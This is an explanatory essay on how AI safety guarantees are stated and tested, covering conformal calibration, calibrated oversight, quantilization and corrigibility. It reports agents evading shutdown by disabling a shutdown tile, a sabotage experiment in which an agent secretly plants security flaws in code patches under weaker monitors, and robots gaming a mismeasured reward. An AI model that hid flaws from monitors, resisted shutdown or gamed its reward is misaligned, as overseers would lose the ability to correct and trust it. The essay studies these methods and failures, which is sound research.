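A 2025 argument treats perfectly safe networks as the exceptional set. It represents a neural network with n parameters as a point in n-dimensional space, and training as a path through that space. It assumes that the perfectly safe networks form a set with fewer than n − 1 dimensions, that training starts from a random point, and that a typical path misses such a set. Under these assumptions, training will almost surely never produce a perfectly safe network.

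The argument depends mostly on its assumption about the dimension of the safe set. In a room, two thin wires usually miss each other, but a wire can easily pass through a sheet of paper, and a path can start inside a safe set that fills part of the room. A heating controller that is safe at any cut-off temperature below 30 degrees has a range of safe settings. The argument that safe networks have no such range is that a small change to the parameters can always reduce a network's safety margin. But if the margin is 0.2 and safety requires only 0.1, a small enough change leaves the network safe. By continuity, the safe networks around it then form a region with the full n dimensions.

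The assumption is more plausible if perfect safety means that a harmful output has a probability of exactly zero. Language models typically give every possible output a nonzero probability, so they can't be perfectly safe in this sense, and a calculation about random starting points adds nothing to that conclusion.

A random start also doesn't imply that training will miss a thin set, because training moves the parameters towards lower loss. For example, if training minimises the sum of the squares of three parameters, the minimum is a single point, which a random start hits with probability zero. But if each step halves the distance to that point, training that starts at a distance of 1 is within a millionth of it after 20 steps. It never reaches the point exactly, but that makes no practical difference if being close is enough.

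The data contradict the argument's further claim that the safe set still has measure zero if we allow a small rate of failure. Of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies, 186 (0.372%) caused a hazard less than 1% of the time. If such policies had measure zero, a random sample would almost surely contain none. As in the dispute over counting arguments, we can't infer from their share among random policies how often training would find one.

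The failure rate we can tolerate depends on how often the system acts and how bad each failure is. A system that makes 1,000 decisions per second and fails once in a billion decisions will fail about every 12 days.

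## Failure rates averaged over test cases

Developers of current AI systems usually measure how often a system fails on a sample of tasks and expect it to fail about as often in use. They rarely have a theorem about a distribution of objectives, but a failure rate averaged over inputs can hide exceptions in the same way.

### Calibrating on held-out examples

Conformal calibration turns a set of past examples into a guarantee about the next one. In an example from Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, a doctor wants to tell each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, as a range that will be right 95% of the time. The simplest version of the method has three steps:

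- Fit a prediction model to half of the past patients.
- Predict the results of the other half, and rank the errors by size.
- Give each new patient the model's prediction, plus or minus an error near the 95% point of that ranking.

With 99 held-out patients, the method uses the 95th smallest error. If the new patient comes from the same source as the others, the error for that patient is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. This works for any prediction model and any distribution of patients, and a bad model only makes the ranges wider.

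However, the 95% is an average over all potential patients. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 patients are under 25. A 5% failure rate could mean 25 wrong ranges among the young and 475 among the rest, or a wrong range for every young patient and none for the rest. A clinic that treats only young patients has a density ratio of 20, so the bound on its failure rate is 20 × 5% = 100%, which the actual rate reaches in the second case. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) includes the same caution about subgroups and adds that the guarantee may not hold if the distribution changes.

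### Guarantees for individuals and for named groups

Each patient would prefer a 95% guarantee for people exactly like them. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem, due to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman, that no method can usefully provide this without further assumptions. If patients differ on some continuous measurement, any method that guarantees 95% coverage for almost every patient under every possible distribution must produce ranges of infinite average length. This is because no two patients have exactly the same measurements, so the data can't rule out that patients exactly like a given one respond quite differently from the others.

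Barber and colleagues then try a weaker demand, which is 95% for every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. One way to meet it is to cut the overall failure rate to 0.5%, because a group that large with more than 5% failures would push the total above 0.5% by itself. But this makes the ranges much wider, and they prove that essentially no method can do better if any set of patients counts as a group. (*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar results for estimating averages and medians.)

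If the designer names the groups in advance, calibrating separately within each group gives each one its own 95% guarantee. Each group needs at least 19 held-out examples, because with 18, even a margin as wide as the largest error doesn't guarantee 95% coverage. If groups overlap, the designer can give each patient the widest range from any of their groups.

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) applies a more flexible approach to language models, where a good average can hide poor results on hard prompts. The designer chooses a set of ways to reweight the prompts, and the method aims to achieve the promised success rate under each one. Because a weighting can be a density ratio, choosing the set amounts to choosing which changes in the population the guarantee will cover. Covering every possible reweighting would mean guaranteeing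 every individual case.

Small groups remain difficult to protect. In predictions of how Alzheimer's disease progresses, *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) reports that separate calibration shrank the range for one rare subgroup to as little as a fifth of the pooled width, without reliably covering that subgroup's outcomes. Using the pooled range as a minimum protects such groups, but gives some other groups wider ranges than they need. None of these methods protects a group that wasn't specified in advance.

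### A calibrated form of attainable utility preservation

AUP penalises an agent for changing its ability to pursue auxiliary objectives, but it comes with no bound on how often the agent does harm, and somebody has to choose the penalty weight λ. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, William Overman and Mohsen Bayati adapt it to fill both gaps. They replace attainable utilities with scores from a set of overseers, which can be any rules or models that rate actions. The agent picks the action a with the highest value of

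U(s, a) − λ Σ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|,

where U is the agent's own score, q_i is the score from overseer i, and a₀ is a cautious baseline action, such as deferring to a person. After each step someone records a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and λ changes by η(ℓ − α), where α is the target loss rate and η is a step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a violation raises λ by 0.285 and a safe step lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 safe steps to undo one violation, so λ holds steady when one step in 20 is a violation.

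The guarantee is that after T steps,

average loss ≤ α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1]/T,

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight at which the agent always chooses the baseline. The proof is mostly bookkeeping. Over T steps, λ rises by η times the amount by which the total loss exceeds αT. But λ can never climb more than one step past λ̄, because from there on the agent takes the baseline action, which by assumption causes no loss. This limits the excess. If λ̄ is 3 and λ₀ is 0, the excess is at most 11 violations, so the bound is 16% after 100 steps and 5.11% after 10,000.

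The theorem involves no probability. It holds for every sequence of situations, even one that an opponent chooses, and the average is over the steps the agent actually took. This is an advantage over ordinary conformal calibration, which needs new cases to come from the same source as the old ones. But the guarantee is still an average, so the 511 violations it permits in 10,000 steps could all harm the same person. The target also works more like a budget than a limit, because every safe step lowers λ, and an agent that keeps preferring a harmful action will eventually be allowed to take it. Overman and Bayati say the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

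### Results with stronger agents and weaker overseers

In the main experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues. It put the most work into one patch per issue, which also got the highest score. About half the time, it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in that patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch alongside four random files from the project. The baseline was the patch the agent put the least work into, which never had a planted flaw.

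| Target rate | Flawed patches deployed | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method clearly controls the rate it is designed to control, but the practical benefit is less certain. At the 5% target, the agent solved seven more issues than the baseline would have but deployed 15 patches with planted flaws, a tradeoff few software teams would accept.

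It also adapted well when the share of sabotaged patches jumped from 20% to 80% partway through. At the 5% target, 6.1% of deployed patches were flawed, compared with 18.2% for a majority vote with an adjustable threshold. In two text-based games with moral dilemmas, a 10% target led to violation rates of 10.9% and 8.2%, down from 21.5% and 30% without oversight.

Overman and Bayati compared their method with the original AUP in a gridworld where the number of animals rises in summer and falls in winter. At nearly the same violation rate, the calibrated agent earned a reward of 70 and the AUP agent 62. In a pair of 70-step examples, the calibrated agent harmed fewer animals in summer (61 against 88, counting those in the cells it entered) but more in winter (55 against 19), for a total of 116 against AUP's 107. The loss recorded only whether a step harmed any animals, so the controller could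 not account for how many.

### Harms that the overseers or the loss leave out

Suppose the overseers check a website's code for security and style, but not for whether blind people can still use the site. If users complain and someone records the loss, λ will rise. The λ needed to prevent the harm depends on how differently the overseers score the harmful action and the baseline. If the harmful action is worth 0.5 more to the agent than the baseline and the overseers' scores for the two differ by 2 in total, a λ of 0.25 is enough to rule it out. If the scores differ by only 0.01, λ has to reach 50, and by then the agent will also have given up most useful actions that the overseers score differently from the baseline.

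If the scores don't differ at all, no λ rules the action out. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that every action other than the baseline gets some penalty. Without that assumption, the agent could do the same harm at every step.

Omitting harms from the loss is worse, because every unrecorded harm counts as a safe step, so λ falls and the agent gets more freedom. If reviewers notice only half of all violations, keeping the recorded rate at 5% leaves a true rate of about 10%. If they never notice a certain kind of harm, the bound still holds for the recorded loss but doesn't limit that harm. This problem didn't arise in the software experiment, because the researchers knew which patches contained planted flaws. In the games, the model that played also judged the violations, so it could have missed the same things in both roles.

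AUP uses random objectives so that designers don't have to list what people value, but the calibrated version needs part of that list in its loss to get its guarantee.

### Average accuracy and reliable accuracy

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a good average can be from reliable performance. Its 544 questions, grouped into 136 families of four close variants, are easy for most people. One example is counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used these answers to calculate how often it would get all 16 answers right if it tried each variant in a family four times.

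The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on this stricter measure. The last column below shows what the stricter score would be if every try had the same independent chance of failing.

| Model | One try | All 16 tries | All 16, if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
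| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The real scores are much higher than they would be if failures were independent, because failures cluster on particular questions. Given four tries at each question, GPT-6.2 Astra would get all four right on 97.5% of questions, all four wrong on 2.1%, and mixed results on 0.4%. This is very close to the extreme case of a system that never fails on most inputs and always fails on the rest. For the typical model, about half of the shortfall came from questions it got wrong every time.

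Naming groups in advance would catch some of these failures, since 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception. But a model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail its close variants. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The 18 models failed 78 of their 108 tries at that variant, but only 11 tries at the other three variants combined. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, so the percentages don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use.

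### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a test with a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including it. A service with a billion conversations a day would have about 100 such failures daily.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from small tests. They estimate the probability that each prompt would cause a failure, rather than recording whether it did, and then study how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts. They found that the logarithm of this highest probability roughly follows a power law. For example, if the worst of 100 prompts has a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so we would expect 10⁻² for the worst of 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the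 worst of 100,000. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution.

The probability of failure on a single prompt can also be hard to measure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but it complied with 74% of them at least once when given 10,000 tries at each. To need fewer samples, the researchers altered a model to make it comply more often, then weighted each answer by its density ratio, which is its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the altered one. A harmful answer with probability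 0.0001 in the original and 0.1 in the altered model therefore counts as 0.001 of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. But even innocent rewording could change a request's probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording doesn't reliably predict the probability for another.

Developers can make their test cases more like real use by drawing them from past conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), researchers at OpenAI took the openings of past ChatGPT conversations and let an unreleased model write the next reply. When the rate of a misbehaviour later changed by at least half, this method had predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a test made of deliberately difficult prompts. Over a wider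 set of misbehaviours, it was right 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, its forecasts of the rates themselves were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. One misbehaviour, using a web browser as a calculator while appearing to search, was 21 times as common as forecast, mainly because the test environment didn't match the real one.

Outsiders can make similar predictions from public chat records. OpenAI reports that 95% of predictions from one such collection were within about a factor of 11 of the real rate. Predictions this rough help tell common failures from rare ones, but they can't show that a dangerous failure is rare enough.

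All of these figures depend on the prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used artificial prompts to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. The probabilities varied substantially with how they generated the prompts. They treat each probability as a property of the model and the prompt distribution together, not as an estimate of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

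Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for it. This would help with failures that are rare in past data, but not with failures that only new abilities or new uses make possible, because past conversations contain no examples of those to reweight.

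## Ways to restate and test a guarantee

No guarantee can protect every possible objective, because any action is bad for some of them. Suppose a robot can leave a lamp on or off. One objective values "on" at 1 and "off" at 0, and another does the reverse. Either choice scores 0 on one of them, and tossing a coin scores an average of 0.5 on each. Doing nothing doesn't help, since it also leaves the lamp on or off. Carey (2019) makes the same point in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*: if what a designer wants but hasn't written down could be anything at all, no strategy can assure good performance. Anyone who offers a guarantee therefore has to choose a class of objectives and defend the choice.

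### Replacing the average

Suppose a robot clears desks. Its designer lists 20 kinds of item, sets an objective of keeping each kind usable, and treats the 20 objectives as equally likely. One method throws away loose notes and keeps everything else, so its loss is 1 on the notes objective and 0 on the others. Another packs everything into a box, which makes things harder to find, so its loss is 0.1 on every objective. Here p(R) is the assumed probability of objective R, and L(R) is a method's loss on it.

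| What the guarantee limits | Formula | Throwing notes away | Boxing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average | Σ p(R) L(R) | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| The average under any distribution q with a density ratio of at most 4 | largest Σ q(R) L(R) with q ≤ 4p | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| The average over the worst 25% of objectives | mean of the five largest losses | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| The worst case in the class | largest L(R) | 1 | 0.1 |

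The two middle rows always agree because limiting the density ratio to M is equivalent to averaging over the worst 1/M of objectives. With a limit of 4, no objective can have a probability above 20%, so the least favourable distribution is spread evenly over the five worst objectives. Setting M to 1 gives the ordinary average, and setting it to 20 gives the worst case in this class. Boxing everything is the better method once M is above 2. Anyone who states a guarantee in this form has to justify their choice of M.

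A superquantile is an average over the most extreme cases. *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking* (2024) uses it to model optimists, who give weight only to the best outcomes, but a cautious designer can apply it to the largest losses. A superquantile is safer than an ordinary quantile, which ignores how bad the remaining cases are. When the robot throws notes away, 95% of objectives have a loss of 0, but a loss limit that covers 96% of them has to be 1. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (2026), which studies agents that maximise a quantile of their reward, notes this sensitivity to small changes in the distribution.

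A worst-case limit has its own problem when some losses are unavoidable. If one of the 20 kinds of item is cut flowers, which wilt whatever the robot does, both methods have a worst-case loss of 1 and look equally bad. Regret solves this by comparing each method with the best one for that objective. Nothing could have saved the flowers, so their regret is 0, and the largest regrets are again 1 and 0.1. A minimax-regret policy is the one whose largest regret is smallest:

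choose π to minimise the largest value, over R in the class, of [best attainable utility for R − utility of π for R].

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues apply this to environments instead of objectives. In their example, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. If the cheese is there in 99% of training mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner succeeds 99% of the time, so training that only gets within 1% of the best average may stop there. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of mazes after training, the same mouse succeeds only 10% of the time. Training against an adversary that picks the mazes with the highest regret prevents this, because the adversary would keep moving the cheese until the mouse learned to follow it. They prove that any policy within ε of the lowest possible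 maximum regret loses at most ε under every mix of mazes in the class.

The adversary can only use mazes that the designer's simulator can produce, and the reward has to be correct in the rare mazes where the two goals differ. In gridworld experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than ordinary training, but the agents still sometimes learned the wrong goal.

The theorem is also less reassuring when the objective is unknown. The mouse can see which maze it is in, so some policy has zero regret in every maze. A robot that doesn't know whether its owner wants the lamp on or off has a maximum regret of at least 0.5 whatever it does. It can reduce this only by finding out more, for instance by asking.

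### Quantilization

In 2015, Jessica Taylor proposed a way to limit harm without listing the objectives it might affect. The designer supplies a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a competent person might take. The agent, called a quantilizer, ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and is indifferent to causing a crash. A quantilizer is less likely to cause one than an agent that always takes the most profitable action, provided that crashes are rare in the trusted distribution.

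Let D(a) be the trusted probability of action a and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The quantilizer drops some actions and makes the others at most 1/q times as likely, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

expected cost = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a).

This is the earlier density-ratio calculation with actions in place of objectives. If q is 0.01 and the trusted distribution has an expected cost of 0.001, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 0.1. This bound holds for every cost function with that expected cost under the trusted distribution, so the designer only needs to know that the trusted actions rarely harm what people value, without knowing what that is.

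The bound can be exact. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely trading strategies, and only the most profitable one causes a crash, with a cost of 1. A maximiser always picks it. With q at 0.01, a quantilizer picks at random from the ten most profitable strategies and causes a crash one time in ten, so its expected cost is 0.1, which equals the bound. With q at 0.001, it always picks the strategy that causes the crash. The bound is then 1, the largest possible cost, so it gives no protection.

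A designer has to balance this against usefulness. Suppose the measured utilities of the trusted actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the hidden cost, on the same scale, averages 0.001. The top fraction q of these actions then has an average measured utility of 1 − q/2.

| q | Average measured utility | Limit on hidden cost | Guaranteed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
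| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| 0.045 | 0.978 | 0.022 | 0.955 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.1 | 0.895 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 1 | −0.0005 |

Taylor also proved that no other strategy can offer a better guarantee of this kind. If a strategy makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution, all of the hidden cost might fall on that action. If the strategy takes an action that has zero probability under the trusted distribution, the hidden cost has no limit. Carey points out that this affects many methods that combine imitation with optimisation. When actions vary continuously, these methods usually settle on one exact action, which has zero probability under the trusted distribution.

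Hidden benefits can also mask hidden harms in an average. Suppose half of the trusted actions secretly do 100 units of good and the other half secretly do 100 units of harm. The average is zero, so the trusted distribution looks safe. But if the harmful half has the higher measured utility, a quantilizer with q at 0.5 takes only harmful actions and does 100 units of harm. Carey proves that when hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

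The bound also weakens over repeated decisions. If an agent quantilizes each of ten decisions with q at 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as in the trusted distribution. This matters if the harm comes from the whole sequence, as when individually ordinary trades together cause a crash. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and depend strongly on the trusted distribution.

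Quantilizing can also protect against errors in the reward, as *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) shows. Suppose an agent can settle in any of 10,000 states, observed rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one corrupted state looks excellent but is really worth 0. A maximiser may settle there permanently. An agent that picks at random among the 100 states with observed rewards of at least 0.99 has a 1% chance of picking the corrupted state, and its expected true reward is at least 0.98. The method guarantees nothing if 100 states are corrupted, because those could be the same 100 the agent picks from.

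Carey tested quantilizers that learned from human demonstrations in three simple games. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward, but its measured reward was how far it leaned. Agents trained to maximise that reward leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximisers in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping robot game, and only when q was 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only game where the theorem applied, and even then it didn't strictly cover the quantilizers because they learned the best demonstrations only approximately.

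Language models provide a natural trusted distribution, since a developer can start from a model that already behaves acceptably. If the developer generates 100 answers and uses the one with the highest score, no answer becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was in the original model. Training a model with a penalty for departing from the original can be much less restrictive. If rewards lie between −B and B and the penalty has weight λ, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives an upper limit of e^(2B/λ) on how many times as likely an answer can become under the ideal result of such training. When B is 1, the limit is about 7 for λ = 1 and about 485 million for λ = 0.1. The second limit is reassuring only if a harmful answer is extraordinarily rare in the original model.

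### Accepting correction under almost any goal

Quantilization limits harm from the start, while Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* aims to ensure that people can correct an agent whatever its goal. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if it knew that any attempt to change its goal would fail. An agent with such a goal has no reason to prevent changes to it.

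The transformation gives the agent an option to reject updates, including shutdown requests, without penalty. It rewards each action according to how well that action would serve the original goal if the agent rejected updates, whether or not it actually does. Accepting and rejecting would therefore earn the same reward, so a small bonus for accepting makes the agent prefer it. The new goal counts only the next reward, but that reward is a prediction of long-term success, so the agent still plans ahead.

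Suppose a task is worth 10, the penalty for unplugging the off-switch is 1, and the bonus is 0.5. People will ask the agent to stop if they can.

| What the agent does | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task and ignores requests | 10 | 10 |
| Unplugs the switch and ignores requests | 9 | 9 |
| Unplugs the switch and accepts requests | 9 | 9.5 |
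| Does the task and accepts requests | 0 | 10.5 |

Hudson proves this works for every *basic* goal, meaning one that doesn't value preventing updates for its own sake. Until someone sends an update, the agent also performs as well on the original goal as before, provided the world responds the same way whichever goal the agent has. This guarantee doesn't need a distribution over goals, and its exceptions are explicit.

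In one gridworld, an agent on its way to a target had to cross a tile that sent a shutdown request 90% of the time. After 64 training runs, the transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89% of tests and ordinary agents in 6%. Giving ordinary agents a large reward for shutting down raised their rate only to 9%. Agents that couldn't reject the request could still prevent it. Most of them first pressed a button that disabled the tile, and none ever shut down.

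In another gridworld, agents picked fruit, and picking certain unripe fruit triggered an update to a policy that picked only ripe fruit. In the version with the most fruit, the transformed agents accepted 98% of updates, while ordinary agents accepted about 5%. The 2026 conference version of *Corrigibility Transformation* adds tests on language models that write code, but these tests apply the method through prompts instead of training.

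The guarantee depends on the agent losing more by sabotaging the switch than by leaving it alone, which loses it nothing. If the agent could also unplug the switch without losing anything, it would have no reason to leave it alone. An extension of the guarantee to agents that create other agents assumes that the designer can list the actions that would create uncorrectable agents.

A transformed agent whose goal ignores vases will also break them until somebody intervenes. Hudson acknowledges that an agent could do permanent damage before people change its goal, and that they may not know what to change it to. So the transformation covers nearly every goal by guaranteeing much less about each one.

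### A small fixed set of values

Aran Nayebi argues for narrowing the set of objectives. Nayebi's *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025) models alignment as a conversation in which people and AI agents try to agree. In the final version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, N participants must approximately agree on M objectives with high probability. Nayebi proves that once N or M is large enough, no amount of computing power or rationality can avoid substantial overhead.

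Part of the reason is that even perfect reasoners have to exchange information that only some of them have. If 1,000 participants each have to communicate ten bits about each of 1,000 unrelated objectives, they need ten million bits in total. Human objectives overlap, so what people say about one may settle much of another, and they could need fewer bits than the number of objectives suggests. But the result is still a good reason not to expect agreement on everything anyone might want.

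Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), therefore proposes five values, in order of priority:

- wait for human approval before acting
- keep the off-switch working
- tell the truth
- avoid irreversible effects, using a version of AUP
- do the task

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the safety values and task utility, with weights chosen so that the task can't outweigh the safety values. Suppose task utility lies between −1 and 1 and has a weight of 1. Succeeding rather than failing then adds 2 to the sum. If the smallest AUP penalty for an irreversible action is 0.1, the weight on AUP has to be above 20. Weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy all the conditions.

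Nayebi proves that, in a single round, an agent with exactly these values waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects. If the designer's estimate of the values or the agent's planning is slightly wrong, the chance of failure is at most proportional to the error. With the weights above and a combined error of 0.001, the chance of failure is at most about 1.1%.

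This still leaves the problem of choosing auxiliary objectives for AUP. In the earlier world with 1,000 features, the penalty for destroying the one that people value could be just 0.001, so the weight on AUP would have to exceed 2,000. Nayebi relies on a diverse set of auxiliary objectives, but diversity alone doesn't ensure that the set includes what people value.

The guarantee for repeated rounds is much weaker than the one for a single round. It requires every safety margin to exceed the largest total that later rewards could add. The conditions on the weights make the smallest margin less than a quarter of the largest possible reward per round, so the theorem can apply only if the discount rate is below 1/9, meaning that a reward one step away counts for less than a ninth of an immediate one. Even at a discount rate of 0.1, the multiplier on the error grows about tenfold with each round.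 The theorem therefore can't support much confidence in an agent that plans far ahead, though these limits don't show that such an agent would fail.

Nayebi also proves that an agent can be corrigible without benefiting people, or benefit people without being corrigible. A benefit is guaranteed only if the human is vigilant and shutdown is harmless, as in Carey and Everitt's work. The paper contains no experiments, and Nayebi doesn't present it as a ready solution for current language models.

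If someone hacks the agent and replaces its values, no general procedure can decide whether it will ever misbehave. But Nayebi shows that an efficient randomised check is possible over a limited number of steps. An auditor can therefore restrict the time a guarantee covers, as well as the objectives.

### Testing a guarantee

Suppose the maker of the desk-clearing robot chooses the method that throws notes away and advertises that it "preserves 95% of what people value on average". The claim is true for the 20 equally likely objectives. Five tests, applied in order, show how much the claim is worth.

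**Changing the distribution.** In an office where 30% of people mainly want to keep their notes, the notes objective is six times as likely as the maker assumed, so the average loss rises sixfold, from 5% to 30%.

**Splitting or merging states** can change the average loss without changing what the robot does. Ten of the 20 kinds of item are stationery. If the maker divides these into 100 narrower kinds, there are 110 objectives and the average loss falls to 0.9%. If the maker instead divides notes into letters, receipts, drawings, drafts and shopping lists, there are 24 objectives and the loss rises to 21%. These numbers depend on how finely somebody describes the world, as does the number of dream states in Dreamland.

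**The maker can search for the objective that fares worst.** Here, checking all 20 shows that the notes objective has a loss of 1. A larger class needs an automated search, similar to the adversary that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use to find difficult mazes. The search should also try combinations and features missing from the original list. In this case, doing so reveals that the robot stacks the papers it keeps, which ruins any objective that depends on their order. A search that finds no failure is weaker evidence, since it may have missed one.

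**Testing objectives people have stated.** The maker asks 50 office workers what matters most on their desks. Twelve say their notes, eight say the order of their papers, and 30 name items that the robot keeps. The robot fails 20 of the 50, or 40%. Eight of those failures involve objectives outside the original class, so reweighting its 20 objectives would not have revealed them. People also leave out things they take for granted, so this test can't replace the search.

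**Publishing the exceptions.** The maker can now say that the robot keeps 19 listed kinds of item, throws away loose notes and doesn't preserve the order of papers. This is a worst-case guarantee for a named class, and it is more useful than the 95% figure because people who care about their notes can put them in a drawer first.

### Who chooses the class, and what caution costs

A maker who can choose the class of objectives after seeing the results can always produce a perfect score. For example, leaving notes and the order of papers out of the class reduces the desk robot's loss to zero without changing the robot. To prevent this, the maker could publish the class before testing, and people outside the company could add objectives to it. People whom nobody thinks to include would still get no protection, as with conformal guarantees for named groups.

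Including everyone also involves trade-offs. *Position: The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* argues that training from human feedback can't be representative of diverse values, computationally practical and robust all at once. It notes that attempts to make systems robust often amplify the biases of the majority. If so, the choice of class partly determines whose interests a developer gives up when these aims conflict, and engineers have no special authority to decide that.

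A wider class also tends to make a system less useful. In the software experiment with calibrated AUP, for example, always using the cautious baseline more than halved the number of issues solved. People may reasonably accept that loss for a system that could do irreversible damage, but if a cautious system is too unhelpful, they may switch to a riskier one.

Worst-case rules can lead to especially bad choices when the worst case is very rare. Suppose a million people use a system. One method has a loss of 0.5 for one of them and no loss for the rest, while another has a loss of 0.4 for everyone. Minimizing the largest loss means choosing the second method, with a total loss of 400,000 instead of 0.5. Limiting the density ratio to 1,000 is a compromise that allows for people like the unlucky user making up as much as 0.1% of users, a thousand times their assumed share. Even then, the first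 method's average loss is at most 0.0005, far below the second's 0.4.
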